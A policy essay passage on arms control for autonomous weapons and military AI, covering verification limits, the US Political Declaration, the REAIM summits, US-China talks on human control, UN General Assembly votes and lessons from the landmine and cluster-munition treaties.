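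A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest rule to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon attachment points. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, according to Altmann, and are unlikely to give them up. States could instead limit features that are at least partly visible.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Size, fuel or battery capacity, and test flights | Fit larger batteries or fuel tanks in wartime |
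| Numbers | Stocks at declared bases and output of declared factories | Hide drones or convert civilian ones |
| Target type | Sensors and warheads | Add a different sensor later |

A limit on target type looks the most useful for the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. A drone with a radar receiver and no camera cannot search for people, whatever its software. But the limit would do little about drones with cameras, because the same camera can find a tank or a soldier.

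*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states could promise not to build huge drone fleets, a promise that would be relatively easy to verify. It concedes that a state might quickly convert a large civilian fleet to military use. Limits on range and numbers would also restrict piloted drones, so armies would have to give up weapons that the treaty was not meant to ban.

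### Investigations and declarations

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. Investigators could examine wreckage, interview witnesses and study videos of an attack. They could often establish who died and what kind of drone was used, but seldom whether a person chose the target. Altmann mentions two possible clues that a weapon acted autonomously: reactions that seem too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

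A state could keep investigators out, blame a pilot's mistake or classify its records. The Pentagon's silence about Minab suggests that outsiders might learn little even when nobody disputes that a strike took place. Sealed records would make investigations much stronger and help a falsely accused state clear itself, but even a perfect investigation would come only after people had been killed.

Finally, states could declare how they review new weapons and publish some of their test methods. A state could evade this measure by leaving a weapon out or describing it falsely. But declarations expose few secrets, and a false one would give whistleblowers and journalists something specific to disprove.

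Self-reporting is common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by whether they had independent verification, self-reporting, consultation or no oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. This record suggests that governments would be reluctant to accept intrusive inspections of drones.

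Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating. Three independent methods that each caught 20% of violations would together catch about 49%, which is above the 40% needed in the example. In practice the methods would not be independent, because a drone hidden in an undeclared warehouse could escape both the inspectors and the recorders. The argument is therefore more convincing for large secret programmes, which are harder to hide and matter more militarily, than for a few illegal drones.

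### When weak verification is enough

Supporters of a treaty can reply that several humanitarian bans have worked without strong verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, although neither ban has compliance measures. Campaign groups do much of the monitoring under the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

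This reply is strongest when cheating brings little military advantage. In the example, cutting the gain from cheating from 4 to 1 lowers the detection rate needed from 40% to 14%, which journalists and intelligence agencies might achieve without inspectors. The reply is also stronger when violations leave distinctive evidence. An army that used blinding lasers would leave many soldiers with similar eye injuries, but a soldier killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone.

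The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on good faith when cheating is tempting and easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Drones that can hunt soldiers despite jamming would be similarly tempting in a major war.

A treaty's purpose also affects how much verification it needs. If a government stops its police from using autonomous weapons against its own citizens, those citizens are safer even if other governments cheat. Humanitarian rules in war can work the same way, since each army that obeys them spares some civilians. But a treaty meant to prevent an arms race or an accidental war needs stronger checks, because it works only if rivals trust each other to comply.

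## Agreements outside the Geneva talks

The CCW's experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, and any single party can still block it because the CCW decides by consensus. Governments that want limits sooner can avoid that rule by endorsing a voluntary declaration, addressing particular risks in talks between leaders, or writing a treaty without the states that object. But so far the major military powers have accepted only texts that require very little of them.

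### The American declaration on military AI

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and published the final version that November. The declaration is soft law, like the OECD AI Principles, but is written for armed forces. It covers military AI in general, including weapons and decision-support software.

The Political Declaration contains ten measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). These include that endorsing states should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and test systems throughout their life cycles. States should also train personnel to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration calls for a "responsible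 human chain of command and control", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It does not prohibit any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

Most of the declaration resembles the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so the United States promised little that it wasn't already doing. Other governments would have to change more to follow it, especially on legal reviews, which only a few countries are publicly known to carry out. A government setting up a review procedure because it endorsed the declaration would be good evidence of an effect, but there seems to be no documented case.

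Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the measures as of November 2023, and the number rose to 54 by March 2024. That month, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Endorsements later reached roughly 60, but China and Russia were not among them.

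It is unclear whether the United States still supports its own declaration. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced it. But in December 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, and two months later it did not join a new voluntary text that repeats many of the declaration's measures.

### The REAIM summits

That text came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside governments. Each of the three summits has produced a non-binding document.

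| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The third comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

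Tech Newsday's *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI use in warfare* (2023) wrongly described the agreement in The Hague as part of an OECD initiative on trustworthy AI. The error seems to come from confusing REAIM with the OECD AI Principles, which are four years older and contain nothing about weapons. China endorsed the 2023 text although it is neither an OECD member nor an Adherent to the OECD's Recommendation.

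The Seoul blueprint has the strongest wording of the three on nuclear weapons. It calls it especially crucial to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them (REAIM, 2024). The United States included the same wording in the first version of its declaration but removed it from the final one. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons.

In other respects the 2026 text is more practical. REAIM participants agreed on 21 recommendations, most of them for governments. Under the recommendations, armies should keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and approve each system only for uses in which they have tested it. Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should take account of factors such as training and fatigue. Participants also encouraged states to consider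 crisis-communication arrangements and visits to each other's facilities.

These recommendations address problems that a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would miss. An audit trail might have settled the dispute over whether Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target. The American declaration is less useful here because its documentation measure concerns how engineers develop a system and would not require a log of each strike.

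But the United States and Israel, whose armies' targeting software has attracted the most scrutiny, are not on the Spanish list, and neither are China, Russia and India. Of the nine countries whose military systems Simmons-Edler and colleagues list, only Turkey and Ukraine endorsed the text. Twenty-seven of the OECD's 38 members endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

Some absences have little to do with opposition to rules. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand also did not sign, although all three wanted the CCW to draft a binding protocol in 2027. Waldersee (2026) reported in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed that day, and that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. The lower total may therefore reflect this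 tension more than any objection to the recommendations.

There is little evidence that the summits have changed how any army uses AI. They have produced a vocabulary and a long report by an expert commission, and they helped lead to UN resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit and argues that any future summit should do more than produce another document.

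### The United States and China

The United States and China have addressed some of the same risks directly with each other. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The South China Morning Post describes this as an understanding that only humans, not AI, should make that decision.

The understanding covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still classify radar signals, estimate the size of an attack and recommend a response. The Seoul blueprint would cover those earlier steps because it includes actions critical to "informing" the decision, but China did not endorse it.

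Little followed for almost two years. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI only as a general area for cooperation when Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, and the two countries had not discussed it further by May 2026. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to have experts from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations. Those experts could work out what requirements warning software must meet for humans to stay in control, which the leaders' statement did not specify.

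In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

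An incident channel could help if two autonomous systems accidentally started firing at each other across a border. Each government could quickly tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. The systems would probably have exchanged fire before the governments spoke, so the channel could only stop the fighting from spreading. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

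Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments could agree on this fairly easily, starting with any autonomous weapon attack that no officer intended, since both would want to hear about it and reporting it need not reveal how the software works.

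The next statement went further but is much harder to rely on. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The following day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI (super intelligence) makes". He also said the agreement meant that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

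These two descriptions would have very different effects. If a person had to be involved in "any" military decision, a drone could not choose its own target, and even the Phalanx might break the rule by picking out a missile. If the rule covered only the launch of a "major" operation, it would permit almost every autonomous weapon, because an officer normally orders the operation that uses the weapon. A swarm of drones that killed everyone in an area would comply as long as a general had approved the offensive.

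In the remarks quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent did not mention a written text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology. Xi's remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, because Xi was speaking about AI in general.

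A clear public promise can make restraint safer when each side would hold back if it trusted the other. A spoken summary does this poorly, because without an agreed text neither side can show that the other has broken its promise. The leaders could fix this by publishing a sentence or two when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Readers would learn more from whether the text used "any" or "major" than they did from Bessent's interview.

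### Voting in the General Assembly

A much larger group of states can act through the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and none has a veto. Decisions on important questions of peace and security need two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, but it can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty and adopt it by vote.

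The Assembly has already adopted one arms treaty that failed under a consensus rule. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, so a major power may later accept a treaty it did not vote for. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

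The majority is just as large on autonomous weapons. The table shows the two latest votes on them and one on military AI more broadly. The 2025 figures come from Bruun and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from Løvold, who does not name the nine states that abstained.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 (Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States) | 7 (Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey) |
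| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States) | 5 (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia) |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States) | 9 |

The 2026 vote took place on 29 October in the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. Support barely changed even though the wording was stronger. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to finish their preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 text calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

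The vote still overstates support for a treaty. The resolution refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour of a binding one, so at least 65 of the 163 are not on its list. The majority also voted to send the matter back to the CCW, where Russia and the United States could block it. Three weeks later, the word "negotiate" disappeared from the CCW's mandate.

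The United States has moved away from the majority position on autonomous weapons. It voted for the 2024 resolution but against the next two. Bruun and colleagues attribute the first vote against partly to the new administration and partly to international tension and the resolution's wording.

The Assembly could also discuss matters that the CCW largely leaves out. When 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for two days of informal consultations, many welcomed the chance to talk about police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups, though most of them still wanted Geneva to remain the main forum. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states had been cautious in other forums because they were waiting for the results of the CCW group, whose mandate was due to end in 2026. The group's new mandate could keep them cautious until 2028.

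States agree less on what to do about other military AI. When the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for views on the subject, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. In his June 2025 report he recommended a dedicated UN process. The General Assembly responded by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, which fall far short of negotiations on rules for targeting software.

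Guterres has repeatedly set deadlines that he has no power to enforce. In 2023 he recommended that states conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. On 23 November 2026, just after the CCW conference, he called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. His call concerned AI in general. The UN's new panel and dialogue on AI cover only civilian uses, so a framework built on them would leave out weapons unless governments changed their mandates.

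### What a treaty without the major powers could achieve

Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN, and have done so twice after the CCW disappointed them. In October 1996, a few months after the CCW had adopted only restrictions on landmines, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a full ban. They adopted the text in September 1997. The negotiators could have overruled objections by a two-thirds vote, and they refused the exceptions the United States wanted. In February 2007, a second group, led by Norway, began work on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. The group adopted a treaty 15 months later.

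Such a treaty helps most if it also changes the behaviour of states that stay out. Suppose its members account for a share m of the world's use of a weapon and give it up completely, and other states reduce their own use by a share s. The total reduction is:

m + (1 − m) × s

If the treaty's members account for 10% of the weapon's use and give it up while other states change nothing, total use falls by 10%. If disapproval leads the other states to cut their use by a quarter, total use falls by 32.5%. If they instead use the weapon 20% more, perhaps because their rivals have given it up, total use rises by 8%. A voluntary text that every state endorsed and that cut total use by 5% would do worse than the treaty in the first two cases and better in the third.

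The numbers are invented, but the landmine treaty gives some idea of what s might be. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. According to the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. During the 2010s the *Monitor* found only a handful of governments laying new anti-personnel mines in any year, although China, India, Russia and the United States had not joined the treaty.

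It is hard to say how much of that restraint the treaty caused. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, but it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty. The public campaign that produced the treaty may have influenced both its use and its exports of mines. American policy has changed repeatedly. Barack Obama restricted the use of mines in 2014, Donald Trump loosened the rules in 2020, and Joe Biden tightened them again in 2022 before agreeing to supply mines to Ukraine in 2024.

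Other outsiders abandoned their restraint in a major war. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and recorded casualties worldwide exceeded 6,000 in 2024, though conflicts elsewhere also contributed. So s may have been substantial when armies had little need for mines, but close to zero when one of them badly wanted to stop an offensive.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course. The treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. The treaty also affected Textron, the last American maker of these weapons, although the United States never joined. Textron said in 2016 that it would stop producing them, citing falling orders and the political climate. But Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023.

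### Members that leave

These treaties have also lost members. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it.

The landmine treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw and does not let a state leave during a war. Ukraine therefore declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. This rule on leaving may have kept Ukraine formally in the treaty, but it did not preserve the ban when Ukraine considered mines necessary.

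The departing states make up about 3% of the landmine treaty's members, and around 160 remain. Most of the remaining members give up little under the ban, because they don't expect to fight a large army on their own territory. The departing states are a better guide to how states would respond to a ban on autonomous weapons, because they are the kind of country that would have to give up a weapon it might need.

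### Applying the precedents to autonomous weapons

Some of the ways the older treaties influenced non-members should also work for autonomous weapons. A member could refuse to let an ally use banned drones from its territory. Banks and pension funds could avoid investing in their makers, and a manufacturer that wanted European customers might sell only versions that wait for an operator's approval.

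Public opinion could also help. Løvold cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. However, the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, and respondents did not have to weigh a treaty against the military disadvantages of giving up the weapons. Support in a crisis would therefore probably be lower.

Disapproval also depends on people being able to recognise the weapon. Anyone can recognise a landmine or an unexploded bomblet in a journalist's photograph, but wreckage rarely shows whether a drone chose its own target. A state outside the treaty could therefore use banned drones and claim that a pilot had controlled them. This would weaken the treaty's influence on outsiders, and s would probably be lower than it was for mines.

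A treaty agreed outside the Geneva talks would be more useful for problems that a member can solve by itself than for those that depend on non-members. The landmine treaty applies in peacetime as well as in war, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons could ban police use, which the CCW cannot easily do because it deals with armed conflict. People in member countries would benefit from that ban whatever Russia or the United States did. The treaty could not prevent an accidental war between two states that had not joined it. A channel for the United States and China to communicate about incidents would do more to prevent such a war than ratification by a hundred other countries.

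States drafting a treaty outside the Geneva talks would also have to decide how much to demand of countries that fear invasion. A ban limited to weapons that target people would let Poland or Estonia keep automated air defences and anti-tank drones, giving them less reason to stay out. However, infantry cross minefields and rivers on foot, and a government that has just left the landmine treaty so it can use mines against them may not want to give up drones that can also stop them.
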